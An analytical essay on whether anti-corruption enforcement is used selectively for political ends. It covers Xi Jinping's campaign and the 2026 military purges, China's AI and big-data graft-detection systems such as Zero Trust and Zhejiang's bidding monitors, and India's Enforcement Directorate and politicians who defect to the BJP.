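Bo Xilai ranked only 49th, which means that few of his associates faced charges. Bo had been party secretary of Chongqing, a province-level city, and many observers considered him the only man of Xi's generation who might have competed with Xi for the leadership. Lorentzen and Lu argue that if Xi had mainly wanted to destroy his rivals, he would have pursued everyone who might help Bo return to power. They call this evidence suggestive, and it does count against the simplest version of the purge theory.

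This evidence counts less against other versions of the argument. Bo's career collapsed before the first case in the data, after his police chief made allegations against him and his wife, so his followers may have been harmless by then or may have found a new patron. Zhou and Ling were no longer contenders for the top job either, but they had spent decades building networks in the oil industry, the police and the party's central offices. A new leader who wanted to remove his predecessors' appointees would have produced much the same pattern of cases.

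### Did the campaign hit the corrupt hardest?

In 2012, just before the campaign, the World Bank asked 2,700 private firms in 23 Chinese cities how much corruption, the courts and licensing hindered business. Lorentzen and Lu found that cities with worse ratings tended to lose more officials afterwards. The firms answered before anyone knew whom the party would pursue, so the campaign cannot have influenced their ratings. But 23 cities is a small sample. The pattern was clear for complaints about courts, but its strength for complaints about corruption depended on how the researchers counted indictments.

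They also examined how mayors and city party secretaries were promoted between 2006 and 2012. In most provinces, officials whose cities grew faster than others in the province had better prospects of promotion. In Sichuan, Shanxi and Jiangxi, where the three big tigers had their local power bases, faster growth did not help and may have hurt; leaders of more corrupt cities advanced instead. These three provinces also lost the largest number of senior officials in the crackdown.

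Across the country, some city leaders had won promotion despite slow economic growth and no experience in the provincial general office, a common route to the top. Lorentzen and Lu estimate that these leaders were roughly eight percentage points more likely to be indicted later than promoted colleagues with better records, a large difference given that the average risk was about 11%. This fits the party's claim that it was punishing people who had bought their posts.

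Lorentzen and Lu measured corruption in a city by counting how many of the leader's colleagues the campaign indicted, so this part of the argument is open to Justice Stevens's objection in *Armstrong*. The evidence on growth and promotion avoids that problem, but an official promoted without merit may owe his post to a patron's favour rather than a bribe, and removing him weakens the patron in either case.

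### Ties to Xi and ties to everyone else

Lorentzen and Lu then tested directly for protection. They listed the 322 people who sat on provincial standing committees in the months before Xi took power. Each committee has about a dozen officials and runs its province. They counted an official as having a potential tie to Xi if the two came from the same province, had attended the same university, or had worked in the same place at the same time.

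| Potential tie to Xi | Indicted by autumn 2015 | Not indicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 41 | 41 |
| No | 27 | 254 | 281 |

At the average indictment rate, three or four of the 41 would have been indicted. Lorentzen and Lu calculate that if ties to Xi made no difference, the probability of a result this lopsided would be about 3%.

The absence of indictments among these 41 people is good evidence of some protection, but not of complete immunity. With a group this small, even a true indictment rate of 7% would produce no cases about one time in 20. Some of the 41 may also have barely known Xi, since people can share a home province without being friends. Xi's associates could also have been more honest. Lorentzen and Lu think this explanation conflicts sharply with Bloomberg's 2012 reporting on the wealth of Xi's family, though they grant that other research gives it some support.

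Among the 281 officials without ties to Xi, a potential tie to one of the other six members of the Standing Committee made no statistically significant difference to the risk of indictment. Those six included Wang Qishan, who ran the discipline commission. With so few indictments, the analysis could have missed a modest effect, but ties to the Standing Committee seem to have protected people strongly in earlier crackdowns. If Xi had become the only leader who could protect his associates, officials had good reason to attach themselves only to him.

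Political protection may also delay punishment without preventing it, which a count of arrests can't show. *The Factional Logic of Political Protection in Authoritarian Regimes* (Trinh, 2025) compares disciplinary cases in the Chinese and Vietnamese communist parties. Vietnamese leaders kept allies from being investigated at all. In China, inspectors did investigate officials in provinces with factional ties to the leader, but punishment came later and was more lenient. Trinh argues that this is because Chinese factions are rigid, so allies can't credibly threaten to switch factions and the leader can offer them less protection. Some of the 41 who looked immune in 2015 may therefore have been punished later.

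### Rivalry in the provinces

Chinese politicians used anti-corruption work against one another well before Xi's campaign. Zhu and Zhang studied the years from 1996 to 2012, when provincial party secretaries had more say over local cases. They suspected that a new secretary would use investigations to break up his predecessor's network, but only if the two had rival patrons among the party's top leaders. They reasoned that the followers of a predecessor without such a patron would be easy to win over, and that a new secretary without one would be too weak to attack.

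When predecessor and successor both had strong patrons who were rivals of each other, provincial prosecutors investigated 13 to 17 more officials a year, 15% to 20% above the average of 83. Investigations did not rise in this way after other kinds of handover, and they seem to have fallen when the two men belonged to the same faction.

Two details make the rise harder to explain as sincere reform. It became clear only in the third year after the handover, though a reformer would presumably have wanted to start sooner. It also largely disappeared when the new secretary had long experience in the province and so already had his own network. Zhu and Zhang's main measure does not record whose followers the defendants were, so the link to the predecessor's network is an inference, though a strong one. Their leading example is Bo Xilai. After he took over Chongqing from Wang Yang in 2007, he led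 a fierce campaign against organised crime and corruption, and many observers suspected that his target was Wang, his competitor for a seat on the Standing Committee.

A politician can also exploit a corruption case without having chosen its target. Provincial party committees oversee the local press, which has little freedom to criticise its own province but more freedom to criticise others. Between 2000 and 2014, newspapers in provinces whose party secretary had a powerful patron in Beijing published more stories about corruption investigations in other provinces, especially those whose leaders had weaker patrons. A party secretary whose province was the subject of many such stories was less likely to be promoted, even after accounting for the number of actual cases there.

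### The case for sincerity

Qian and Tang think the campaign is a genuine attempt to save the party's legitimacy and make officials obey its rules. They argue that a publicity stunt would have ended years ago, and that a factional purge would not have reached so many people from such varied backgrounds. They also point out that by prosecuting Zhou Yongkang, Xi broke an unwritten rule that protected past and present Standing Committee members from criminal prosecution.

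Part of their case depends on a misreading of Lorentzen and Lu, whom they cite for the claim that an official's factional ties do not affect the risk of investigation. That is a fair summary of the result for the six leaders other than Xi, but it leaves out the result for Xi himself, whom the purge theory is about.

Carothers has a more persuasive version of the argument. He accepts that the campaign has spared Xi's family and close allies, but says this "politically motivated carve-out" does not stop it from reducing corruption overall. The numbers support this view, since most of the four million were minor officials, and convicting a village accountant does nothing for Xi's hold on the leadership. An enforcer can be strict with minor officials while being selective about which senior ones to pursue.

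Carothers also shows that the inspections extend well beyond corruption. He sorted the 459 reforms that 30 provinces and other institutions promised after one round of inspections in 2018 and found that just under 30% directly concerned corruption. The rest dealt with poor management, weak implementation of party policy and insufficient loyalty. Fujian province organised more than 10,000 small groups to teach officials political slogans and produced television series meant to inspire "deep gratitude" to Xi. The same inspectors check officials' finances and their loyalty, so officials have reason to be careful about both.

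### Whether corruption fell

Nobody can count bribes directly, and a rise in arrests could mean more corruption or more effort to catch it. Researchers therefore look for indirect economic evidence. Carothers notes that sales of luxury goods fell, companies spent less on travel and entertainment, expensive restaurants and hotels lost business, and officials received smaller discounts on apartments. Some of this may only show that officials became more discreet, because a bribe paid into a foreign bank account does not affect luxury sales.

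Land sales provide better evidence. Qian and Tang describe research by the economists Ting Chen and James Kung, who found that local governments had been selling land at a discount to firms connected to the families of top leaders. These discounts became much rarer during the campaign, and corruption fell significantly in provinces where Xi had recently installed new leaders. The beneficiaries had been among the best-connected people in China, so the campaign did more than punish the weak. But Xi's new appointees owed him their jobs, so appointing them could both reduce corruption and strengthen his control.

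The campaign also made many officials so afraid of inspectors that they avoided decisions involving money or business, a problem the party calls "not working" in its documents. Qian and Tang cite strong evidence that the crackdown slowed growth and investment, but they also cite studies that found it improved firms' performance.

### What the public concluded

Xi said in 2014 that the party had to fight corruption to win the people's support. Wang and Dickson's *How Corruption Investigations Undermine Regime Support* (2021) tests whether investigations have that effect. They surveyed about 8,000 people, half in 2010 and half in 2014, in the same 49 places, and asked how much they supported the central party on a scale from 0 to 10. They then compared how support changed in provinces with many investigations and in provinces with few.

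Every additional 200 investigations lowered support by about 0.4 points, from an average of around 8. Wang and Dickson attribute this to people learning how corrupt their officials were. Extra investigations lowered support among respondents who had believed officials were honest, but had no effect among those who already thought them dishonest. Wang and Dickson also considered whether people had simply become less afraid to criticise the party, but responses to their question about fear showed no such change.

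They note that they measured the effect of more investigations compared with fewer, not the effect of the campaign as a whole, which may have raised support everywhere. They also couldn't ask about Xi, because Chinese surveys do not allow direct questions about individual leaders. The party may therefore have lost trust while Xi, who was punishing its officials, gained it. If so, the campaign would have strengthened Xi relative to the party, but these surveys cannot show whether this happened.

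### The removal of the generals

Lorentzen and Lu left military leaders out of their network because so little information about them was public. The campaign has since come to centre on the armed forces. More than 100 senior commanders have probably been purged since 2022, according to an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Li (2026) cites in *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges*.

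The most important of them is General Zhang Youxia, who ranked second only to Xi in the military. He and General Liu Zhenli, the chief of staff of the Joint Staff Department, came under investigation in January 2026. In late August both lost their seats on the state Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. That left Xi and one other active member on a body that once had seven, as AsiaOne reports in *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).

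The party expelled both men on 21 September. *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports the official charges that the two had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal and dishonest to the party, and taken huge bribes for helping others win promotion. The cases were to go to military prosecutors. The announcement gave no amounts and did not name anyone who had paid, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence is. It treated disloyalty as an offence alongside bribery. AP's *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026) quotes Xi as saying in March that there "must be no one in the military who harbors disloyalty" to the party.

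A month later the Central Committee, the body of senior officials that formally elects the party's leaders, met for four days. It adopted a resolution on "Full and Rigorous Party Self-Governance", according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). It also confirmed the expulsion of a record 33 people. Sixteen were from the military, according to Puranoticia's *Xi Jinping realiza la mayor purga en el Partido Comunista chino* (2026). The civilians included Ma Xingrui, a former party secretary of Xinjiang, and Liu Jianchao, a former senior diplomat.

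A deputy head of the discipline commission told reporters the next day that the party had "eliminated serious hidden dangers". Analysts cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says 'eliminated dangers' after 33 expelled* (2026) have a different explanation, that Xi was preparing to extend his rule at the party congress due in the second half of 2027. Loo (2026) notes in *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* that many observers expect him to seek a fourth term there.

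The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) describes Zhang as a close ally of Xi, which suggests that closeness to the president does not guarantee safety. Xi may now be punishing corruption even among his friends. Or, with his old rivals gone after 14 years, he may be removing allies who have enough standing and followers of their own to resist him. The charge about cliques fits the second explanation better, but an officer might build such a following through bribery for promotions, so both could be true. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know about officers who did the same things and kept their posts, and the party publishes nothing about them.

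The beneficiaries are easier to identify. *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright, 2026) reports that General Zhang Shengmin, who led the military purges, has won a seat on the Politburo, the party's top leadership body of about two dozen people. Newly promoted generals have taken over key commands. Observers quoted in CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) say that acting or unconfirmed officers appear to hold many of the other senior posts. Those officers have a strong reason to please Xi, who chairs the Central Military Commission and can decide whether they stay.

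## Corruption-detection software inside China's party discipline system

The party's discipline inspectors also use AI auditing tools, which search records for signs of fraud, corruption or rule-breaking. The inspectors already choose whom to investigate. The software could make those choices fairer by flagging allies and rivals alike, or it could just give the inspectors more true charges to choose from.

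### Zero Trust

An early system was called Zero Trust. The public account of it comes largely from one February 2019 South China Morning Post article, Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, which draws on interviews with researchers and local officials, most of them unnamed.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, developed the Zero Trust software with the party's internal control bodies. It could search more than 150 protected government databases and map an official's relatives and friends. It looked for events such as a jump in savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the name of the official, a relative or a friend. If a village had received money for a road, it could check satellite images to see whether the road existed. It gave each suspicious event a risk score, the estimated chance that the event was corrupt,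 and alerted the authorities if the score passed a threshold. One researcher said the software was usually right but poor at explaining how it had reached its conclusions.

According to Chen, Zero Trust had helped catch 8,721 officials since 2012 for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. A computer scientist on the project said that after an alert, a superior could contact the official and steer him away from worse mistakes. This may be kinder than prosecution, but the superior then holds damaging information about a subordinate and can choose whether to use it.

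The trial covered only 30 relatively poor counties and cities far from the centres of power, about 1% of the country's administrative areas. A researcher said this was meant to avoid large-scale resistance from bureaucrats, especially the most powerful. Even so, Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province, had reportedly switched the system off. An inspector in Ningxiang, where it was still running, spoke of "enormous pressure". Some officials raised the reasonable but convenient objection that no law allowed a computer to open sensitive databases.

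Chen's article does not break down the 8,721 people by rank or estimate how many of them inspectors would have caught without the software. Later accounts have exaggerated parts of the story. Xiong writes in *The Sword That Cuts Inward* that Zero Trust was reportedly suspended in several provinces, but the three places Chen names are all in the same province.

### DeepSeek in discipline offices

In March 2025, inspectors in Suihua, a city in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang, reported using the Chinese language model DeepSeek to examine welfare payments. RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, describes three dead people still receiving old-age subsidies through collusion inside and outside the public service. News Minimalist's *Chinese local governments use AI to identify corruption* mentions 11 suspicious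 cases. The result is believable but modest, because comparing a list of payments with a list of deaths is an ordinary database search, and neither account explains what the language model added.

RSIS reports that DeepSeek uncovered a bribery network of 20 shell companies in 72 hours, and that the job would have taken people three months, but it gives no source or location. Xiong places the case in Zhengzhou, but according to News Minimalist, officials there said only that the model had helped uncover potential misconduct in auctions of state assets. Without a named defendant or a court case, the 72-hour figure should not be treated as documented.

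*PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a Chinese think tank's finding that at least 72 local governments had deployed DeepSeek, mostly for customer and business services. The party's discipline bodies have moved more cautiously. In *用AI查贪官*, the commentator Ma Jiangbo (2026) reports that the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection said in June 2026 that it would develop language models for discipline work "steadily and prudently". Ma says the models mostly give guidance, pass on notices and help with documents, while detection still consists mainly of checking data against rules that people wrote.

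### Zhejiang's system and the Feng Jiang case

The best-documented system of this kind is in Zhejiang, a rich coastal province. It started in 2021 to monitor low-level officials and expanded to 40 areas of government the next year. According to Ma, it connects 153 databases and other systems, holds 6.4 billion records of officials using their powers, and runs more than 2,900 detection models. Its designers studied over 1,000 past corruption cases and wrote rules based on the methods they found. A provincial inspector quoted by Xiong compared each model to a layer of filter paper for the data.

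Much of the benefit comes from combining records that look normal separately. A village official in Xiangshan county was drawing a government allowance for his post while claiming more than 50,000 yuan in unemployment insurance. Two departments held the records, and neither had reason to suspect him until the software compared those records.

Zhejiang's most famous case began with a city lighting project in Jiangshan. Years after the contract was awarded, the software reanalysed the scores of the 26 bidders. The winner's qualifications were unremarkable, but its score was far above average (Lü Qian, 2026, *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜*). The software issued warnings about biased experts and bid-rigging. Investigators then found that the company's owner had used Feng Jiang, a manager at the city's state asset office, to reach the official in charge of the tender, and had paid 500,000 yuan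 in bribes. Inspectors detained Feng in January 2025, and a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison that November, according to Reuters' *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*.

After this breakthrough, investigators used the software to recheck other projects in which Feng and the other suspects had taken part, and found more problems. The first search had led from a contract to a person, but this one started with people and looked for offences, which is the order Robert Jackson warned about. Investigators already had good reason to suspect these people, but the software could run the same kind of search on anyone the inspectors named, even without a first alert.

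### The 2026 bidding guidelines

The national planning agency and seven other bodies issued guidelines on AI in public bidding in February 2026. Under the guidelines, AI tools should look for irregularities in tender documents, supervise the experts who score bids, and "dig for clues to suspected bid-rigging" that can help the authorities enforce discipline and the law. Werner (2026) reports in *China Issues New Guidelines to Accelerate AI Adoption in Bidding and Tendering* that the main uses should be running in selected provinces and cities by the end of 2026 and nationwide by the end of 2027. The guidelines call for algorithm registration and audits, and leave final decisions and legal responsibility with people.

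In Zhejiang, software helps evaluate bids for water projects. At one tender with 288 bidders, it took 29 minutes to check whether the bids met the formal requirements, which officials say was 49 times faster than experts. Officials also claim 99.9% accuracy. These figures, from Ji (2026), in *AI评标，如何守住裁量边界*, describe clerical checks, so they are not evidence that the software can detect corruption. For the technical part of a bid, the software gives experts an assessment but no score. Experts are free to disagree with it, but they have a reason not to, because the water authority reviews large differences between their judgments and the software's, which can enter an expert's supervision and credit records.

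### From an alert to a punishment

People make decisions at every stage, starting with which part of government the software examines. In 2026 the discipline commission's annual communiqué named bidding as a priority for big data and AI. A Peking University researcher quoted in China Newsweek's *整治招投标领域腐败，中央纪委出手了* (2026) says such communiqués express the will of the leadership, and that work designated a special campaign usually gets extra staff and resources. In July the discipline team at the customs administration introduced 65 models for screening tenders, covering more than 40,000 projects.

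Officials also decide how far back to look. In *招投标倒查13年，问责大潮来了* (2026), Ma reports that Jiangxi province extended its review of old tenders from three years to 13, back to November 2012, and that more than ten other provinces are following with the same starting date. Xi became party leader that month, but electronic bidding also began to spread that year, so the date may have a technical reason. A review meant to punish the networks of Xi's predecessors would probably start earlier.

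Software can examine only the offices that supply it with data. A discipline official who worked on Zero Trust said that no officials wanted to hand over their data, but that they "usually comply with a bit of pressure". An office powerful enough to resist that pressure would go unexamined even without a formal exemption.

Staff then decide which alerts to pursue. A lead, in the party's terminology, is a possible violation that inspectors may investigate. Local figures suggest how much filtering takes place before an alert becomes one:

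| System | Alerts | Leads | Leads per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang, to August 2025 | 198,000 | 59,000 | 30 |
| Wuhan housing repair funds, August to November 2026 | 260 | 65 | 25 |
| Jingmen party inspection office | 3,900 | 85 | 2 |

The Zhejiang and Wuhan figures come from Ma, and the Jingmen figures come from an essay translated in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption* (Cowhig 2026). The ratios do not measure accuracy, because each place defines an alert differently. Zhejiang officials say they verified 73% of the alerts. If that applies to all 198,000, about 145,000 were correct, yet they produced only 59,000 leads. This gap does not prove that anyone was protected, because several alerts may have formed a single lead and many may have concerned small errors that departments could correct themselves. It does mean that staff had a lot of room to choose which alerts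 to pursue, and the published totals do not break down the alerts they set aside by rank or political connections.

Some alerts don't lead to a case because officials find no clear evidence of wrongdoing. In Shanghang county, Fujian, software flagged two transport projects for possible bid-rigging. Officials compared the bidders' documents, deposits, computer identifiers and internet addresses, and so far have found no clear evidence of bid-rigging, according to Southeast Net's *从“人海”到“数智” 上杭县交通运输局依托大数据强化交通工程建设招投标监管* (2026).

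Inspectors next decide whether to open a case and whether to detain the suspect. In Xuyong county, Sichuan, software warnings led investigators to 35 abnormal winning bids. They opened cases against seven people and detained one. In Wuhan, the 65 leads resulted in cases against 107 people, 57 of whom had been punished by early November. Lü warns that investigators who treat an alert as fact may prejudge the case. Prejudgment is especially dangerous in China, where the courts almost never acquit an official once inspectors have detained him.

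Chinese officials present these human decisions as a safeguard. Ma explains that officials avoid the popular phrase "AI anti-corruption" because punishment needs a legally responsible person, and the machine should only supply leads. Human review protects people from the software's mistakes, but it does not prevent selective accountability, because an inspector can still drop a sound alert about an ally and pursue an equally sound one about a rival.

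### Does the software choose political targets?

None of these sources documents a case in which software flagged an official for belonging to the wrong faction. The known alerts concern odd scores, duplicate payments and missing work, and the people caught were mostly minor officials. The evidence for more senior cases is thinner. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026), a China Daily article, describes investigators using data analysis to trace the business relationships of Li Yong, a former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC, and connect them to decades of work records. A court sentenced Li to 14 years for bribery in 2025, but the article does not claim that software first identified him as a suspect.

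Some software applies openly political criteria. Chongqing's discipline commission uses such software to monitor the "political ecology" of 255 party committees in districts, departments, state companies and universities. China Discipline Inspection and Supervision News's *科技赋能政治监督* (2026) reports that 27 offices supply the data, including the audit office and the organisation department, which handles appointments. The criteria include political leadership and ideological guidance as well as the use of power. The software has issued 323 warnings, including one that flagged a city-owned company for weak party-building and the risk of losing state assets.

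This software combines political conformity and financial risk in one assessment, so a committee could receive a warning even if no one in it had stolen anything. But it assesses organisations, and there is no evidence that it favours one faction. The city's own party committee oversees the work and manages the 255 committees, so it is presumably not one of them.

The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that China has placed detection software under a body that already selects its targets. Cowhig similarly argues that the software's effect in practice depends on who controls the data and the criteria for suspicious behaviour. Political targeting has not been proven, but this is weak reassurance because most of the figures come from the party or media it controls. A proper test would compare what happened to similar alerts about officials with different patrons, but outsiders cannot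 see those files.

### The case that the software restrains officials

Xiong argues that Western critics have misunderstood these systems, which monitor people who hold public power, not ordinary citizens, and issue warnings when officials depart from established norms. China Daily's *AI赋能反腐败和国家治理* (2026) also argues that AI can strengthen checks on power, provided there are clear rules, public participation and effective accountability.

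The old system relied heavily on complaints, so an official could be safe if nobody dared to report him. Software that scans every contract doesn't depend on someone coming forward, and it may flag an ally whom no inspector would have thought to examine. Closing that alert can also leave a record that a later inspector might find. The reported resistance to Zero Trust suggests that some officials took the threat seriously. More recently, a procurement scholar interviewed in Phoenix's *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026) said some bodies that award contracts had become nervous even about ordinary meetings with companies.

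Software that restrains officials can also concentrate power over them. A county leader who can no longer hide a rigged contract has less freedom to steal, which is good for the public. He also has more to fear from his party superiors, who decide which alerts to pursue. Public participation and outside accountability would make that power harder to abuse, but outsiders cannot see which alerts inspectors closed or why.

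## India's Enforcement Directorate and politicians who change parties

Outsiders can follow cases against Indian politicians much more closely than cases against Chinese officials, because India has competitive elections, open courts and newspapers that track who is under investigation. Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) has led the national government since 2014. Its opponents accuse it of using the Enforcement Directorate, a financial crime agency in the Ministry of Finance, to pursue opposition politicians and of ending the pursuit when they change sides. They call the BJP a "washing machine" because politicians who join it supposedly come out clean.

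### What the agency can do before a verdict

The Directorate gets most of its power from the Prevention of Money Laundering Act of 2002. Laundering means handling the proceeds of another crime, so the agency needs an underlying offence, such as bribery, that another body has already taken up. That body is often the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), the national government's anti-corruption police. In 2015, according to The Wire, the Directorate decided that it could also rely on a private complaint once a court had acted on the complaint. The Directorate had closed an inquiry into the Congress party leaders Sonia and Rahul Gandhi for lack of an underlying offence, and the new rule let it start again from a complaint by the politician Subramanian Swamy.

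Officers can search and arrest without a warrant, as Dawn noted in March 2024. They can also "attach" property, or freeze it so the owner can't sell it, before anyone has proved it came from crime. An attachment expires after 180 days unless an official body confirms it. Factly, an Indian data journalism site, puts the value of attachments confirmed in the financial year 2024–25 at 94.8 billion rupees, or about $1.1 billion.

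Bail is unusually hard to get. If the prosecutor objects, a judge may release the accused only after finding reasonable grounds to believe that he is not guilty and is unlikely to commit an offence while on bail. The accused therefore has to argue much of his defence before the trial, often from jail. The law also puts part of the burden of proof on him and lets prosecutors use statements he made to the Directorate's officers. The lawyer Siddharth Luthra told The Wire that this combination was a "perfect recipe" for curtailing the presumption of innocence.

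Very few cases reach a verdict. *ED conducted 9,964 searches since April 2021* (Surabhi, 2026) gives official figures of 4,377 new cases and 903 arrests up to February 2026. The government later reported 4,622 new cases over five years and 43 convictions, according to The Wire. The Directorate prefers to count only the cases that courts have decided, which gives it a success rate of 93%. For most people it investigates, the punishment is the searches, the frozen property and sometimes months in jail, and the agency largely decides who faces it.

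### Who comes under investigation

In September 2022 The Indian Express, a national newspaper, counted 121 prominent politicians whom the Directorate had investigated under Modi. The Wire reports that 115 of them, or 95%, belonged to the opposition. Under the previous government, led by Congress, the opposition's share was 54%. The Indian Express counted CBI cases separately. The Quint's *CBI, ED Investigations* reports that those cases involved 43 opposition politicians out of 72 under the previous government and 118 out of at least 124 under Modi.

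Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the Directorate's figures. Even if opposition politicians made up 85% of the guilty, an agency that ignored party would pick 115 or more of them in 121 cases only about once in 2,000 tries. But nobody knows their real share of the guilty, and the count is hard to interpret without it. Allegations are common, since 251 of the 543 members of the lower house face criminal cases of some kind, according to The Pioneer's *251 Lok Sabha MPs, 14 Chief Ministers face criminal cases* (2026).

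The change between governments is harder to explain away, though the BJP has a possible answer. Corruption cases concern past conduct, and in 2014 the people who had recently held national office were mostly from Congress and its allies. That would explain why the early cases were mostly against the opposition, but it becomes less convincing with each year that the BJP itself awards the contracts and licences.

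The official figures can't show whether the Directorate treats parties differently. In March 2025 an opposition member of parliament asked how many politicians the Directorate had cases against, by party, and whether cases against the opposition had increased. The Ministry of Finance replied that it did not keep a breakdown by party or any information about an increase. *Cases registered by ED* (Ministry of Finance, 2025) lists 193 cases over ten years, with two convictions and no acquittals on the merits. Yet that total covers legislators, political leaders and "anyone affiliated with any political party", so somebody must have checked that these people had an affiliation.

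The agency opened 138 of the 193 cases in the five years from April 2019. The two people convicted were Hari Narayan Rai and Anosh Ekka, both former ministers in the eastern state of Jharkhand, who were each sentenced to seven years in prison. Two verdicts are far too few to compare conviction rates between parties.

The timing of the Directorate's operations also raises suspicion. A 2026 Indian Express report, summarised by The Wire, found that the agency was particularly active in opposition-run states with elections approaching. In West Bengal it carried out about 20 operations in two months shortly before the vote. The agency says it follows the evidence. Comparing the parties before and after election day, as Nyhan and Rehavi did, would be a stronger test of whether politics affects the timing.

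### Twenty-five politicians who changed sides

In April 2024 the Indian Express reporter Deeptiman Tiwary published a list of 25 prominent politicians who had joined the BJP since 2014 after facing action by national agencies over alleged corruption. He found that the move brought a reprieve for 23 of them, with three cases closed and 20 stalled. He found no sign of a reprieve for the other two, Jyoti Mirdha and Y. S. Chowdary.

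Eight of the 25 politicians named in Scroll's *23 out of 25 Opposition leaders who joined BJP fold since 2014* joined parties allied with the BJP. Ten of the 25 came from Congress and the rest from six regional or smaller parties. The details below come from Scroll and The News Minute.

| Politician | Subject of the case | Changed sides | State of the case in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himanta Biswa Sarma | Saradha investment fraud | 2015 | No progress since the switch |
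| Suvendu Adhikari | Narada sting operation | 2020 | CBI still waiting for permission to prosecute, requested in 2019 |
| Praful Patel | Aircraft leases for Air India | 2023 | Closed by the CBI after eight months |
| Ashok Chavan | Adarsh housing development | 2024 | Halted by the Supreme Court |

Mumbai police closed a case against Ajit Pawar, a senior politician in Maharashtra, in October 2020, while his coalition governed the state. They reopened it after the BJP returned to power there, and closed it again in March 2024, after he had joined the BJP's alliance. The usual slowness of Indian justice cannot explain three reversals that each followed his political fortunes. The first closure suggests that other parties' allies benefit too.

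The police are a state force, but their decision also affected the Directorate, because its laundering case depended on the underlying offence. But the Calcutta High Court let a laundering case continue against a former company director whose name the CBI had dropped from its charges (Das, 2026, *'Omission From CBI Chargesheet Is Not Judicial Discharge'*). So when another agency drops a suspect but keeps the case, the Directorate may still be free to pursue him, and any decision to stop would be its own.

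### What else could explain the reprieves

Tiwary compares the same politicians before and after they switched parties, which avoids the base-rate problem. The comparison does not include politicians who faced similar cases and stayed in the opposition.

That matters because stalling is normal. The 193 cases produced only two convictions, so a journalist could also describe many opposition politicians' cases as stalled. If 18 of 25 similar politicians who never switched also had cases that stalled, switching would account for about five of the 23 reprieves.

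Some of the 20 stalled cases are also weak examples. Six of the 25 politicians changed sides in 2024, only weeks before the general election, so Tiwary could observe only a short period afterwards. A court stopped the proceedings in Chavan's case. The delay over Adhikari began while he was still in the opposition. *PM’s anti-corruption slogan a sham, reveals Indian Express report*, an article in the Congress-linked newspaper National Herald, blames the speaker of the lower house for not answering the CBI's request.

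Investigations also go quiet after a raid, while officers spend months reading what they took. If a raid prompts a politician to leave his party, that quiet will look like a reward even when it isn't one. And the 25 cases are not 25 separate decisions, since 12 of the politicians were from Maharashtra and many of them moved in the same two party splits.

Politicians also have other reasons to leave. DW quotes complaints that Congress cannot organise itself against Modi or the BJP's enormous party machine. This weakens the claim that investigations cause defections, but not the claim that defectors then get better treatment.

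The list is therefore good evidence that some defectors, most clearly Pawar, received favourable treatment, but much weaker evidence that defection brings relief 92% of the time. A better study would count summonses, searches and attachments in the year before and the year after each switch, and do the same for politicians with similar cases who did not switch parties.

### How a stalled case secures loyalty

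Officials told Tiwary that the stalled investigations remained open and that they would act "if required". They presumably said this to rebut the charge of favouritism, but an investigation that can restart at any time also gives its subject a reason to avoid displeasing the government.

A defector who is thinking of going back to his old party would gain *G* by leaving, but there is a chance *q* that his case would then revive and do him harm *C*. If he weighs only these, he stays as long as *q* × *C* is greater than *G*. If *C* is ten times *G*, he stays whenever the chance of revival is above 10%.

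A stalled case is more useful than a closed one to a party that doubts its new members. Closing the case brings *q* close to zero and makes the defector much freer to leave, while stalling it leaves *q* under the control of whoever controls the agency. Keeping a case stalled also takes almost no effort. Under the money-laundering law, *C* can be high even if the evidence would never produce a conviction, because the accused can be jailed and have their property frozen before any verdict.

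Kuchma's officials in Ukraine kept their files secret, but Indian newspapers report the raids, the changes of party and the lack of further action. Other politicians under investigation can therefore see that changing parties seems to stall a case. Outlook India's *Aaya Ram, Gaya Ram* reports that Tapas Roy, for example, left the Trinamool Congress, then West Bengal's governing party, and joined the BJP in 2024 after the Directorate had raided him.

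Old cases may be keeping Chhagan Bhujbal in the BJP's alliance. The Directorate arrested him in 2016, and he later followed Pawar into the alliance. The Wire describes him as openly unhappy there but without the courage to leave. Fear of the cases would explain why he stays, but so would a veteran's reluctance to start again elsewhere.

Adhikari, a defector, became chief minister of West Bengal after the BJP won the state in 2026. His government had approved the prosecution of nine officials by mid-May, and in June it restored the CBI's full authority to work in the state, which the previous government had withdrawn in 2018 (Singh, *West Bengal Government restores full CBI authority*, 2026). His rival Abhishek Banerjee alleges that investigators never summoned Adhikari over the Narada sting (The New Indian Express, *‘You cannot fight politically, so it is a bulldozer’*, 2026). If that case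 is still open, the national government has some leverage over one of its own chief ministers, whether or not it intends to use it.

The protection is not complete. Vikas Garg is another exception, besides Mirdha and Chowdary. He has run the economic cell of the BJP's Delhi branch since 2024 and now faces money-laundering charges over an illegal betting app (Tiwari, 2026, *Why the ED is going after a BJP leader*). But he is a party functionary, and losing him does the BJP little harm.

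### The case against Arvind Kejriwal

Arvind Kejriwal, who founded the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), never changed parties. He was chief minister of Delhi when his government privatised its liquor shops in November 2021. The lieutenant governor, whom the national government appoints, recommended a CBI investigation, and Delhi abandoned the policy in 2022. The Pioneer's *Delhi HC to hear CBI's challenge to Kejriwal, Sisodia discharge* (2026) describes what followed.

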